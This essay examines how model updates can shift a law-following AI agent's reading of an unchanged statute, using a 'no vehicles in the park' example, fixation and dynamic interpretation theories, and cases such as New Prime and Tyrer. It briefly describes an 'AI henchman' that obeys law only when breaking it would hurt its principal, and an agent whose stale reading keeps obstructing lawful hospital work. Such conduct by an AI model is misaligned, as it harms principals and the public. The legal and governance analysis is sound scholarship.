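# Model updates and version drift in an AI agent's reading of the same law

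## How a model update can change what an AI agent takes the law to require

A law-following AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person or organisation, called its principal, and that its developers design to refuse illegal orders and illegal means. The agent might file tax forms or plan delivery routes. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, including answers to questions about what a statute covers. Because the model supplies those answers, a change of model can change them. The agent may then begin to do something it used to refuse, or refuse something it used to do, even though the statute is the same and no court has issued a new ruling on it.

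The main statement of the idea is a law review article, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). It argues that agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should be loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law. It warns against the "AI henchman", an agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt its principal. The threat of prison and disgrace can deter a human official from following an unlawful order. Software faces neither, and immunity rules often protect the government that runs it from lawsuits, so its design has to provide some of the restraint that punishment provides for people. An earlier web version of the article, *Law-Following AI* (2025), describes a precedent in the law of agency, under which a human agent has a duty to obey lawful instructions and no others.

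*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for tying an AI agent to law rather than ethics. Democratically enacted law is more legitimate than a company's moral views, it comes from a short list of recognised sources, and it has established processes for settling disputes about what it means. A model update weakens the last reason, since it can change the agent's answer without going through any of those processes.

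The proposal has critics, and its proponents raise some of the objections themselves. Strict automatic compliance could give force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to enforce to the letter, and in an autocracy, an agent that rigorously follows the law could become a tool of repression. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore would not require an agent to obey every law (murder matters more than jaywalking), and they would let it take some legal risk. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) places the proposal in a wider field that also includes using methods of legal interpretation to guide how AI systems reason.

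### Why the agent has to judge for itself

Earlier writers on the subject mostly imagined that programmers would translate a few legal rules into code. A program with a speed limit written into it follows that limit until someone edits the number. O'Keefe and colleagues think this approach is too narrow now that language models can read statutes directly, and they want agents to follow a broad body of law without anyone translating it first. Their approach covers much more law, but it has a drawback that gets less attention. The rule is no longer fixed in code, so a model update can change how the agent reads it.

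On their account, the agent should sometimes ask a lawyer. But an agent that stopped for legal advice at every doubtful step would lose most of the speed that made it worth having. So the agent must work out as it goes whether to refuse an order and whether a step it is considering runs too great a risk of breaking the law.

Whether models do this well enough changes as models improve. O'Keefe and colleagues cite LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, on which GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, while models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023. According to the workshop report, GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher on the same benchmark than GPT-3.5, which is older still. A gain of that size is good news for the proposal, but it also means that the newer model answers many legal questions differently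 from the older one.

### One ordinance, two versions

Suppose a town ordinance reads, in full, "No vehicles in the park", and does not define "vehicle". A delivery company uses a law-following agent to plan routes for couriers on electric cargo bicycles, who would save eight minutes a trip by riding through the park. Version A of the agent's model counts these bicycles as vehicles, so the agent routes every courier around the park and refuses when a dispatcher orders it to use the park path. The provider then replaces version A with version B, which does not count the bicycles as vehicles, and the agent starts sending couriers through the park. Neither the town council nor a court has changed the law. The company may notice that deliveries are faster without knowing that the model has changed.

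The story does not show which version is right. If the ordinance covers cargo bicycles, the update has started a series of violations. If it does not, the update has corrected version A's mistake, which added eight minutes to each trip for no legal reason.

Legal writers have long used a ban on vehicles in parks as a test case, because people agree that a car is a vehicle but disagree about most other cases. Lee's *Judging Ordinary Meaning* discusses under its own heading whether a bicycle is a vehicle, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the example of an ambulance. An AI agent that plans a courier's route can't leave such questions open, because it has to send the courier either through the park or around it.

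### Where a reading comes from

A model's reading is its answer to whether a statutory term covers given facts. This answer depends on how the model was made and how someone asks the question. Nobody at the provider writes a list of what counts as, for example, a vehicle.

A model's reading of a law depends first on its training text. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge who has asked chatbots about disputed words, saw the amount of that text as a reason to consult them. Because it ranges from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads, he thought a model should be able to predict how ordinary people use a word. He was looking for ordinary meaning, which is what a legal text's words would convey to an ordinary speaker of the language. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) doubt that a large amount of training text is enough to find it. They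 think a model that explains a word is likely drawing much more on what people have written *about* words, in dictionaries, textbooks and online language forums, than on how people use them. If so, two models could disagree about cargo bicycles because their makers gathered different pages of that sort, even though ordinary usage had stayed the same.

Developers then train the raw model further on examples of instructions with suitable answers, and on people's judgments of which answers are better, to steer how it behaves. Even if none of this training mentions bicycles, training meant to reduce needless refusals could still change the model's answer in a doubtful case from "vehicle" to "not a vehicle", without anyone having made a decision about parks.

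The prompt is the text that the model receives at the moment of use: the agent's standing instructions, the ordinance, the facts, the question, and whatever the agent's search tools have fetched. From all this the model computes a probability for each possible next word. Purushothama and colleagues measured readings at exactly this point, by comparing the probability of "yes" with the probability of "no" as the first word of the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that version A gives "yes, a vehicle" 55 per cent and version B gives it 45. The model has moved by ten points and the courier's route has changed completely. (Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating such figures as the model's degree of confidence.)

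The principal does not see how close the decision was. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* objects that a model's single answer leaves out the competing readings at issue in a legal dispute and presents a contestable choice as a fact about language. In the park example, the two versions might differ in method. The workshop report discusses whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, who goes by what the words convey, or a purposivist, who goes by what the law is for. Version A might rely on a dictionary definition of "vehicle" as a means of transport, and version B on the idea that the town wanted to keep cars off the grass. A competent lawyer could defend either reading, so it is hard to call the change a malfunction.

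### The law, the reading and the constraint

The update changed the model's reading of the ordinance, and with it the agent's operative constraint, meaning what the agent in fact refuses or permits itself to do because of that reading. The update did not change the ordinance itself, which either covers cargo bicycles, doesn't cover them, or leaves the point open until a court decides it. Saying that the agent's obligations changed overnight is therefore true only if "obligations" means the constraint the agent acts on.

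The agent's reading of the law largely determines what it will refuse to do because, in O'Keefe and colleagues' definition, it refrains from what it *believes* would break the law, whether it reaches that belief by its own judgment or by predicting what a court would say. But they would also allow the agent some legal risk, so a new version could agree that the bicycle is probably a vehicle, tolerate a little more risk than its predecessor, and send the couriers through the park anyway. Testing only its reading of "vehicle" would not reveal this change.

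An AI agent has no obligations in the strict sense today. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that the law imposes duties on persons and AI agents are not persons, so telling them to follow the law is at present a bit like telling cows or rocks to do so. The park ordinance therefore binds people and companies but not the routing software.

The remedy in *Law-Following AI* is to make AI agents "legal actors". The law would have to treat an agent's actions as its own and impose duties on it, but would not have to grant it any rights. The paper notes that the law already separates rights from duties in the other direction, by protecting young children and future generations while imposing fewer duties on them than on competent adults, or none. The web version answers the objection that an AI system is only a tool by comparing it to a knife. We blame the stabber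 and not the knife, but if a knife could perceive that it was about to be used in a murder and could retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it to do so.

A simpler approach would be a legal fiction that treats an agent's act as illegal whenever the same act by a human would be illegal. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) grants that this needs no new legal category and matches how people already talk. He prefers real duties in some cases, mainly because agents may come to act in ways that no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, which would leave a judge with no human act for comparison. The fiction also fails for any law written only for AI systems, because a human could not break it. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) has since critically evaluated the proposal's legal analogies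 and technical feasibility.

If a legislature adopted the proposal, the delivery agent would owe a duty under the ordinance. The update would not change that duty, because the duty would come from the ordinance, not the model. It would be harder to decide whether versions A and B were one duty-bearer or two. O'Keefe notes that courts may need a doctrine for when several instances of the same or similar models count as a single actor. He has copies in mind, but the same difficulty arises when an update replaces one version with another.

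### Four reasons for two different answers

When an agent answers the same legal question differently on Monday and on Tuesday, the model is only one suspect.

Answers can also differ by chance. Systems of this kind usually pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, which is called run-to-run variation. In 2024 Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether "vehicle" includes a bus, a bicycle, a skateboard and other objects, running every prompt 100 times. They argued that the spread of replies is better evidence of ordinary meaning than the model's single best reply, and they checked it against a survey of more than 2,800 people. FindLaw reports that Judge Newsom ran a smaller test of the phrase "physically restrained",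 putting one question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. ChatGPT and Claude mentioned physical force, physical means or physical barriers every time, while Gemini sometimes left those terms out but kept the idea. In the park example, suppose version A says "vehicle" in 97 runs out of 100. With 200 trips a day and a fresh judgment for each, about six couriers would ride through the park on an ordinary day, even before an update.

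Rewording the prompt can also change what an agent takes the law to require. Purushothama and colleagues took 138 scenarios about insurance cover and asked each question in nine forms. One form swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", another put the question in the negative, and another reversed the order of two options. These slight changes could lead to very different conclusions. A company that moves to a new model will often rewrite the agent's instructions on the same day, and then nobody can tell from the new routes alone which change led the agent to send bicycles into the park.

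The law itself may also have changed. If the council adds a definition of "vehicle" that leaves out bicycles, the agent should start using the path. O'Keefe and colleagues count tracking changes in the law among the core tasks of such an agent. A change is harder to classify when a court ruling appears in the new model's training text but not in the old model's. The agent's answer then changes on the day of the update, but the ruling is the cause.

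Version drift occurs when a change of model changes how an agent reads the same legal text on the same facts. To detect it, a tester has to give both versions the same prompt and the same law, often enough that chance can't explain the difference in their answers. Different models do read the law differently. Purushothama and colleagues tested GPT-4 and fourteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that judgments were inconsistent across model families and sizes.

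How to treat the couriers depends on what determines the meaning of "vehicle". One view is that the meaning was fixed when the council enacted the ordinance, so no later model can change it. Another is that the meaning can develop, which leaves open who may develop it. A third is based more on authority than on a theory of meaning, and holds that courts and officials should settle the reading and the model should follow it.

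## The view that a statute's meaning is fixed when it is enacted

On the first of these views, the meaning of "vehicle" in the park ordinance was settled when the council passed it. Later changes to the English language, or to anyone's software, cannot alter it. The fullest defence of this view comes from a debate about the US Constitution. *The Fixation Thesis* (Solum, 2015) argues that what a constitutional provision communicates is set when it is written and ratified. Solum thinks this is true of all communication, including contracts and court judgments, so the argument applies to a town ordinance with little change.

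His first example is a twelfth-century letter containing the word "deer", which in Middle English meant an animal of any kind. A reader who takes it to mean only the antlered animal has made a factual mistake about language, however natural. The same kind of mistake is possible with the Constitution, which promises the states protection against invasion and "domestic violence". A reader who knows only today's sense of that phrase would think the clause concerned abuse in the home.

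According to Solum, two things fix what a text communicates. One is how people use its words and grammar when it is written, because an author can't rely on conventions that don't exist yet. The other is context, the circumstances that writer and readers both know about, which also belong to a particular time. He argues that anyone who accepts this for letters and recipes but denies it for laws has to explain how else a law communicates.

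His recipe example (adapted from another scholar) fits the case of AI agents best. Suppose "kale" once meant what we now call radishes. A modern cook who follows an old recipe and buys the leafy vegetable has a false belief about the recipe. When someone corrects her, her belief changes, but the recipe meant radishes all along. A model's reading of a statute is like the cook's belief. It can improve or get worse with each new version of the model, while the statute's meaning stays the same.

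### How a later sense misleads: *New Prime*

American courts apply much the same idea to statutes. In *Perrin v. United States* (1979), the Supreme Court called it a "fundamental canon" that statutory words should generally take the ordinary meaning they had when Congress enacted them. The Court repeated this in *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018) and *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019). *New Prime* also shows how a reader can misread a statute without noticing.

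Dominic Oliveira drove trucks for New Prime under agreements that labelled him an independent contractor and required disputes to go to a private arbitrator. He brought a class action claiming New Prime denied its drivers lawful wages, and the company asked the court to order arbitration under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. The Act exempts the "contracts of employment" of seamen, railroad employees and other workers engaged in interstate commerce. Everyone agreed that Oliveira worked in interstate commerce, and he agreed to assume for the appeal that he was a contractor. The remaining question was whether a contractor's agreement can be a "contract of employment".

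A reader today would probably reason that only employees have contracts of employment. A contractor is not an employee, so on this reading the exception doesn't apply to his contract, and the dispute goes to arbitration. The reasoning is sound in present-day English, and the Court granted that many lawyers now would understand the phrase that way.

But the first step is false for 1925. Dictionaries of the time treated "employment" more or less as a synonym for "work", and the Court found no evidence in the legal writing of the period that a "contract of employment" required a formal employer and employee. Congress also used the broad word "workers" in the same clause. Under that older meaning, a contract of employment is any agreement to perform work, so Oliveira's agreement falls within the exception and a court can't force him into arbitration. New Prime objected that "employee" and "independent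 contractor" already had distinct meanings by 1925. The Court replied that "employee" and "employment" share a root but developed at different times and in partly different ways. All eight justices who took part joined the opinion.

The strange spelling and setting of a medieval letter give readers reason to suspect that "deer" once meant something different, but "contracts of employment" looks entirely modern. If a trucking company had used a law-following agent to sort drivers' complaints before 2019, an agent that relied on the current sense of the phrase would have sent Oliveira's complaint to arbitration. A newer version of its model might well have done the same. In that case, a comparison of the two versions would have shown no version drift, even though both were wrong.

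The Court gave two reasons for keeping the old meaning. If judges could give old words new meanings, they would risk amending statutes without following the Constitution's procedure for legislation. They would also upset the expectations of people who had relied on the settled meaning. Both reasons apply with more force to a model provider. A judge who gives a word a new meaning holds a public office and publishes an opinion that others can appeal or criticise, whereas a company that releases a model update does neither, and the people who relied on the old reading may never learn that it has changed.

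The canon holds only "generally." A statute may refer to an outside body of law and require readers to follow it as it changes. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that such a statute takes in later amendments, though it found no such reference in the Arbitration Act. An agent that reads such a statute differently this year may be doing what the original text requires.

### What fixation implies for an update

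In the cargo bicycle example, version A counts the bicycles as vehicles and version B does not. If the ordinance's meaning was fixed when the council passed it, and that meaning settles the question, one of the versions is wrong. It makes no difference that version B is newer or that it reflects how most people now talk.

The update can't have changed the law either, though strictly this conclusion requires one more premise than fixation. Solum separates the thesis that meaning is fixed from what he calls the Constraint Principle, which holds that judges and officials ought to be bound by that meaning. Originalism, as he defines it, combines the two. He thinks many of originalism's opponents could accept the first and reject the second, in which case courts might sometimes depart from what a text originally communicated. But one can reject the Constraint Principle without supposing that a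 software company has the power to depart from a statute, so the conclusion about updates holds whether or not one accepts the principle.

This gives the fixation view a clear advantage in describing version drift. It can call a change of reading an error or a correction because there is a fixed meaning to compare the readings with. The company whose couriers now ride through the park wants to know whether they are breaking the ordinance, and on this view the question has a factual answer, at least in principle. Finding that answer is difficult, particularly for a language model.

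### Why models are badly placed to recover a past meaning

A model learns words from its training text, most of which is recent. Engel and McAdams list the basic training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo as 410 billion words gathered from the web, 19 billion from another web collection, 67 billion from two sets of books, and 3 billion from English Wikipedia. The first collection makes up about four fifths of the total. The web and digitised books include some old texts, so the training data certainly contains some English from 1925. But users don't ordinarily tell the model to give that English more weight when the statute is old.

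Solum distinguishes a string of words, which anyone can write again at another time with another meaning, from the text that a legislature adopted on a particular date. Only the adopted text has a fixed meaning. An agent whose prompt contains only the words "No vehicles in the park" has the string but lacks the date and circumstances of enactment, which helped fix the text's meaning.

As new versions train on newer text, their sense of a word may also shift with current usage, though this probably explains less of version drift than it seems to. Ordinary words usually take decades to change meaning, and providers replace models far more often. If an agent's reading of "vehicle" changes between releases, a change in training is a likelier cause than a change in English. Training on recent text does create a lasting bias toward reading old statutes with current meanings, which all versions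 can share.

Human readers have the same weakness. In an earlier version of their paper, Engel and McAdams discuss the legal scholar Anya Bernstein's finding that judges have cited nineteenth-century English novels for the meaning of twentieth-century American statutes, although word meanings can change considerably in a century. But a judge can consult a dictionary from 1925, as the justices did in *New Prime*, and identify it in the opinion. A model that answers from its training alone provides no such record of its sources. It may also give the right answer for a reason that won't carry over to other cases. If its training data includes text from after 2019, that data very likely includes the *New Prime* ruling, so a correct answer about "contracts of employment" is weak evidence of how the model would interpret an old phrase that no court has examined.

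Engel and McAdams tested this view most directly in one of their experiments on the word "vehicle". They compared GPT's answers with a human survey that Kevin Tobia published in 2020. The whole study covered 25 objects and ran each question 100 times, which took 42,500 requests and cost about fifty dollars.

Engel and McAdams chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over GPT-4, which was stronger on most benchmarks, because they wanted to see disagreement. If the evidence in the training text splits 51 to 49 on whether a bicycle is a vehicle, a model built to return the best answer might say "yes" nearly every time, which would obscure how close the question was. They feared that GPT-4's greater accuracy came with this loss of information, though they did not test this. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo at a setting where it gives each answer about as often as its own probabilities predict.

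Asking GPT directly, "Is the following a vehicle?", worked badly. GPT put eleven of the 25 objects at 100 per cent and three at zero, and gave fairly confident answers about wheelchairs, toy cars and drones, where Tobia's respondents hesitated. Asking it to define "vehicle" first did not help much. The best results came when Engel and McAdams told GPT about the survey and asked it to estimate how many participants had said yes, on a seven-step scale from "almost none" to "almost all". They consider this method good enough for now to justify some confidence, but want much more testing.

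*Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, objects that the two researchers adjusted their question by trial and error until it fitted part of one survey about one word. Even then, the fit was good for trucks, cars, buses and mopeds but poor for wheelchairs, skateboards and toy cars. The critics advocate a rival method, searching large text collections for evidence of how people use a word, but their objection is strong because the fit was best mainly in cases where nobody needs help.

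Engel and McAdams tested historical meaning by asking GPT about the 1950s in two ways. In the first, GPT had to imagine that people in that decade had answered the survey, and guess how many would have called each object a vehicle. This was meant to capture the word's extension, the collection of things it applies to. In the second, GPT had to imagine people today who first reflect on what the word covered in the 1950s and then apply that understanding to the object, by analogy if the object did not exist then. This was meant to capture the word's intension, the definition or set of features that makes something count as a vehicle.

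Overall, GPT rated objects as less likely to count as vehicles in the 1950s than today. Its answers also depended on which of the two questions it was asked. The definition-based question made it more likely to include bicycles, canoes, carriages and Second World War trucks, while the other made it more likely to include golf carts, helicopters and mopeds. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect, since the appeal of a definition is that it can cover new kinds of object. But the comparison is hard to interpret, because the questions also differed in whether GPT had to imagine the opinion of people in the 1950s or people today.

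The larger problem is that there was nothing to check the answers against. Tobia's respondents lived in 2020, and nobody can now survey the residents of a town in 1955. Engel and McAdams could compare GPT's answers about the 1950s only with its answers about the present. The experiment therefore shows that GPT gives different figures when asked about the past, but not whether those figures resemble what people in the 1950s thought. Newer models than GPT-3.5 Turbo may well be better at this, but there would still be no survey from the 1950s to check their answers against.

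GPT did no better with context, the other half of Solum's account. Engel and McAdams gave it six different reasons, one at a time, for a town's ban on vehicles in its park, and its answers barely changed. One of the larger differences was for pogo sticks, which scored 36 out of 100 when the purpose was to spare visitors noise and fumes and 50 when it was to prevent accidents. With 100 runs for each reason, no difference for a single object was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Engel and McAdams point out that more runs would make the differences significant but not larger. A reader who considered the circumstances of enactment would presumably have changed their answers more.

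One way to avoid these problems would be to train a model only on text from before the statute's date. It could not apply a later sense of "employment", because its training data would contain none. But the surviving text from an earlier period overrepresents people who got into print, and if developers then taught the model to answer questions with examples written today, they would reintroduce some current usage. The training data would also contain nothing about electric cargo bicycles. Someone would have to describe one in the vocabulary of the time, and the model might give a different answer for "a bicycle with a small motor" than for "a motorcycle with pedals". A dated dictionary or an official definition may be a more practical source for a law-following agent, though it raises the separate question of who keeps it current.

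### What a fixed meaning leaves open

If one version of the model is wrong, the view that meaning is fixed at enactment doesn't help us identify which. Supreme Court justices often disagree about what a statute meant when it was enacted. *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States* (2018) concerned whether stock options that railroads gave their employees were "money remuneration" under a 1937 tax statute. Gorsuch wrote for the majority that they were not. According to Justia's summary of the ruling (2018), the majority reasoned that Congress in 1937 understood money as currency that a recognised authority issues as a medium of exchange. People can buy and sell stock for money, but they don't usually pay for things with it.

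The Court split five to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States*. The four dissenters thought that "money" was ambiguous and that the tax authority's broader reading deserved deference, under a doctrine the Court has since abandoned in *Loper Bright*. Thomson Reuters' *Supreme Court employee stock options aren't compensation under RRTA* reports that they also relied on evidence from the period, in this case 1938 regulations that counted a commodity, service or privilege with an agreed value as a form of money remuneration. So nine judges with full briefing and access to the historical record disagreed over a common word from 1937. When two versions of a model disagree over such a word, the agent's owner can conclude from that alone only that someone should look into it.

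A harder objection is that even a perfectly known meaning may not settle the case. No council member in, say, 1960 had an electric cargo bicycle in mind. Solum answers one form of this objection. He imagines a college dormitory that bans residents' furniture from its common areas before anyone has invented the bean bag chair. When a student later puts one there, the rule applies to it, even though the meaning of "furniture" has not changed. The text still communicates the same thing, but the facts to which people apply it change. An agent may therefore give new answers about new objects without any drift in its reading of the old word.

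The bean bag is an easy case, however. For the difficult ones, Solum relies on a distinction between interpretation and construction. Interpretation is finding out what a text communicates. It is an empirical inquiry, and its results are true or false, even when too little evidence survives to tell. Construction is deciding what legal effect the text should have, and it rests on reasons of value, such as respect for elected legislatures or fairness to the parties. Construction always takes place, but it usually passes unnoticed. When the text gives each state two senators, nobody has to argue about what to do. It becomes visible where the words are vague, or irreducibly ambiguous, or leave a gap. In this "construction zone", as he calls it, the meaning is as fixed as ever but doesn't decide the case. (Not all originalists accept that the zone exists, and some would close it with a default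 rule, for instance that judges defer to elected officials when the text is unclear.)

On this view, if historical research shows that townspeople in 1960 used "vehicle" for anything on wheels that carries people or goods, the word plainly covers cargo bicycles and version B is wrong. But if the word meant something driven by an engine, cargo bicycles are a harder case, because they have a motor but the rider also pedals, and the townspeople of 1960 had no settled practice for such a machine. Versions A and B could then agree entirely about the meaning of the word and still route the couriers differently, without either making a linguistic mistake. Each would in effect have made a small policy decision about the park, and evidence about the English of 1960 could not show which decision was correct.

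How often that happens depends on how much the original meaning contained, and some scholars are far more sceptical about this than Solum. *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning* accepts that constitutional texts have minimal meanings that nobody disputes ("two" means two). But it denies that any richer, uniquely correct meaning existed as a matter of historical fact where people of the founding generation disagreed about a provision, which they often did. The same could be true of a town council. If half its members assumed that bicycles were vehicles and the other half assumed that they were not, there may be no fact about bicycles for either version to get wrong. Solum can reply that this makes the fixed content thin rather than changeable. That reply successfully defends his thesis, but it doesn't give the courier company the answer it needs about bicycles.

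A new version is unlikely to stop counting cars as vehicles. Updates most easily change answers that were already close, like the invented 55 and 45 per cent for the cargo bicycle, and many of these will be cases in which the word itself is vague. Fixation deals well with a phrase like "contracts of employment", which has a definite older sense that a modern reader misses. But many of the readings that change between versions will probably fall in the construction zone, where somebody has to choose a reading and a theory of original meaning doesn't determine who that should be.

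## The view that a statute's meaning can develop, and who may develop it

Some lawyers think judges may read a statute differently from their predecessors even though its text is the same. William Eskridge, an American law professor, wrote the best-known general defence of this view, first in a 1987 article and then in a 1994 book, both called *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*. He wants judges to consider the circumstances in which a statute now applies, along with its words and history. In his view, a clear and recent text usually settles the matter, but present circumstances count for more when the words are open and later events have overtaken the legislators' assumptions.

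He argues in part that judges do this anyway. Legislators rarely had a view on the exact question that reaches a court forty years later, so a judge who asks what they would have wanted has to supply much of the answer from her own time. He also compares the judge to an agent who has long-standing instructions from a principal but can't consult the principal on every decision. A good agent adapts the instructions when following them literally would defeat their purpose.

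*Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983) fits his account well. Federal tax law exempts charitable and educational organisations. Until 1970 the US tax authority exempted private schools regardless of their policies on race. It then announced that it could no longer justify exempting schools that discriminated, although Congress had not changed the wording. The Supreme Court upheld the new reading by eight votes to one.

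Eskridge would say that the statute's meaning had developed. The Court reasoned more cautiously that a charity had never been allowed to act against settled public policy, and that the country's policy on race was now firmly settled. Either way, an agency and then a court changed the result, and Congress could have overridden both with a new statute.

### The British rule that a statute is "always speaking"

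In the UK Supreme Court's *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Revenue and Customs* (2023), Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows said that courts should generally take account of changes since a statute became law, even changes that nobody could have foreseen. Lawyers call this presumption the "always speaking" principle. Passages reproduced in 33 Bedford Row's *Statutory Interpretation (Collatory Case)* give a practical reason for it, which is that Parliament can't keep amending every statute as the world changes. *Is a digital newspaper a newspaper* (2023), a post on the legal blog Head of Legal, calls the presumption the opposite of American originalism, because it means that a statute is normally read according to what its text means now.

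The leading case on whether a statute's meaning can develop is the House of Lords' decision in *Royal College of Nursing v Department of Health and Social Security* (1981). It concerned the Abortion Act 1967, which protected people from prosecution "when a pregnancy is terminated by a registered medical practitioner", meaning a doctor, if certain other conditions held. In 1967 the only methods were surgical. From 1971 doctors began to report a method that used a drug to induce labour, which could take up to 30 hours. A doctor inserted two tubes. Nurses, following the doctor's written instructions, then started and adjusted the flow of the drugs that ended the pregnancy. The doctor had to perform only two of the nine steps. The nurses' professional body wanted to know whether its members were committing a crime.

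The judges decided by three votes to two that nurses who carried out parts of the procedure were not breaking the law. Lord Diplock thought Parliament had expected abortion to be a team effort, like other hospital treatment, so he read the Act as requiring a doctor to take responsibility throughout but not to do everything personally. Lord Keith reached the same result by reading "termination of pregnancy" as the whole course of treatment. Both found a meaning in the Act broad enough to cover a procedure unknown to Parliament in 1967, and neither claimed that the meaning of the words had changed since then.

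Lord Wilberforce dissented, but later courts adopted the test he proposed. The Law Society of Scotland's *Statutory interpretation* says that the judgment in *News Corp* began its account of the rule with his words. On his test, a court may apply an old statute to new facts if they are of the same kind as the facts Parliament had in mind, or if the statute has a clear purpose that can be fulfilled only by extending it. The court should be more reluctant if the statute is restrictive, and much more so if the new subject is "different in kind or dimension". It must never ask what Parliament would have done about a case Parliament did not consider and then supply the answer itself. He thought the nurses' role was a new dimension, and would have left the matter to Parliament.

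Suppose an agent applied this test to the park ordinance. A loaded cargo bicycle is the same kind of thing as a motorcycle if the council wanted to keep out anything heavy and fast enough to injure pedestrians, but not if it wanted to keep out exhaust fumes. Versions A and B could both apply the test competently and disagree about the bicycle.

British judges disagreed in much the same way in *News Corp* over whether digital editions counted as "newspapers", which were free of value added tax. The first tribunal said no, the next said yes, and the Court of Appeal and the UK Supreme Court both said no. Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows thought that digital editions were different in kind from print editions, and European Union law prevented them from extending the exemption. Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but thought that different sorts of later change need different treatment. For a new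 technology, he would ask whether the new object falls within the statutory meaning.

Lord Hoffmann gave the clearest explanation of what changes under this rule in *Birmingham City Council v Oakley* (2000), a case about a lavatory with no washbasin nearby. As Estates Gazette reported, he accepted that judges may add new content to a legal concept, but not that they may replace it with a different concept. For example, he said the word "vehicle" has the same meaning as in 1800, although it now covers machines that no legislator could have imagined then. Solum could agree with all of this, as his bean bag example shows.

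They would find it harder to agree about *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). The statute defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but the House of Lords held that it covered cloned embryos, whose creation involves no fertilisation. The court relied on the statute's purpose to reach a result that the words alone could not support. Lord Steyn said that Acts are generally "always speaking", except for the rare ones that deal with one particular problem.

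### The living instrument and evolving treaties

The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Tyrer v United Kingdom* (1978). A juvenile court on the Isle of Man had sentenced a fifteen-year-old boy to three strokes of the birch for assault. The European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, prohibits "degrading" punishment. The judges called the Convention a "living instrument" that they must interpret in the light of present-day conditions, and said that the penal standards then common among European states were bound to influence them. They held by six votes to one that the birching was degrading.

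Birching was an old punishment, familiar to the people who drafted the Convention, so the Court was applying a newer standard of what degrades a person, not an old word to new facts. The answer for identical facts would probably have been different in 1950, even if one says, as Hoffmann did about cruelty, that the *concept* of degradation stayed the same. Version drift also produces different answers on identical facts. The doctrine has limits. In *Johnston v Ireland* (1986), the Court refused to find a right to divorce in the Convention, because the drafters had deliberately left it out and evolving interpretation could not put it in.

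The meaning of other treaties can develop too. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a right to navigate a river for purposes of "commerce". In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that the word now covered carrying tourists, because states that use a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration normally expect its meaning to evolve. On this reasoning, the parties consented to the change when they made the treaty.

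In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) apply treaty law to AI agents that would refuse to break a designated treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must take into account the parties' later agreements about a treaty and how they apply it in practice. An agent that never changed its reading would therefore eventually misread the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi conclude that a treaty-following agent would need frequent retraining or access to a database of later agreements.

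They do not give the agent authority over the treaty's meaning. The agent interprets the treaty to keep its own conduct within it, and its reading binds nobody else. They suggest that states could set up a tribunal as the authoritative interpreter, so that agents would not be tied forever to one text from one date. But a tribunal that moved too far from the states' intentions might "induce drift" in the treaty and in the agents' behaviour.

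Maas and Olasunkanmi also raise the possibility that agents' actions might count as state practice if the law attributed them to the states that deploy the agents. Each agent could make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. A treaty could direct agents to look mainly at how other agents apply it. They see this as a way to keep readings stable and hard to manipulate, though they admit that treating agents' readings as a state's own view of the law would be contentious. It could also make readings less stable. An update that changed how one state's agents behaved would produce a mass of new practice, which would then be evidence of what the treaty means, so drift in a model could become a development in the law. That development would at least rest on the consent of the states that signed the treaty, which an ordinary model update lacks.

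### Why a newer reading may be the better one

These doctrines are a good reason not to treat an agent's old reading as the safe one. If a hospital had used a law-following agent to plan its staff rota in late 1980, the agent should have refused to assign nurses to the drug procedure, because the Court of Appeal had just held unanimously that their part in it was unlawful. The House of Lords reversed that ruling three months later. An agent that kept its old reading would have gone on obstructing lawful treatment, when British hospitals were carrying out several thousand of these procedures a year.

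A newer model may also be better at legal reasoning. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues notes that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades a few years later. If version A counted cargo bicycles as vehicles because it reasoned badly, keeping its reading would preserve the mistake.

On the developmental view, version A may also have been right when the company deployed it, and version B may be right now. On the fixation view, training heavily on recent text is a source of error. If current conditions bear on what a statute requires, some of that text becomes useful evidence. But the judges in *Tyrer* looked at the penal policy of European states, and Lord Diplock looked at accepted medical practice. What a model learns in training is closer to how people on the web use a word, which is a different kind of evidence.

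### Why a training run has no authority to develop the law

A changed reading can be right, but it does not follow that a software update is an acceptable way to change one. Under each of these doctrines, particular people have the power to decide. British judges have this power under a constitution that lets Parliament reverse them, and the Strasbourg judges have it under a treaty. Neither group's power depends on being the best readers of the law. In the nurses' case, five of the nine judges who considered the question at three levels thought the practice unlawful, but the view of three judges in the House of Lords determined the law.

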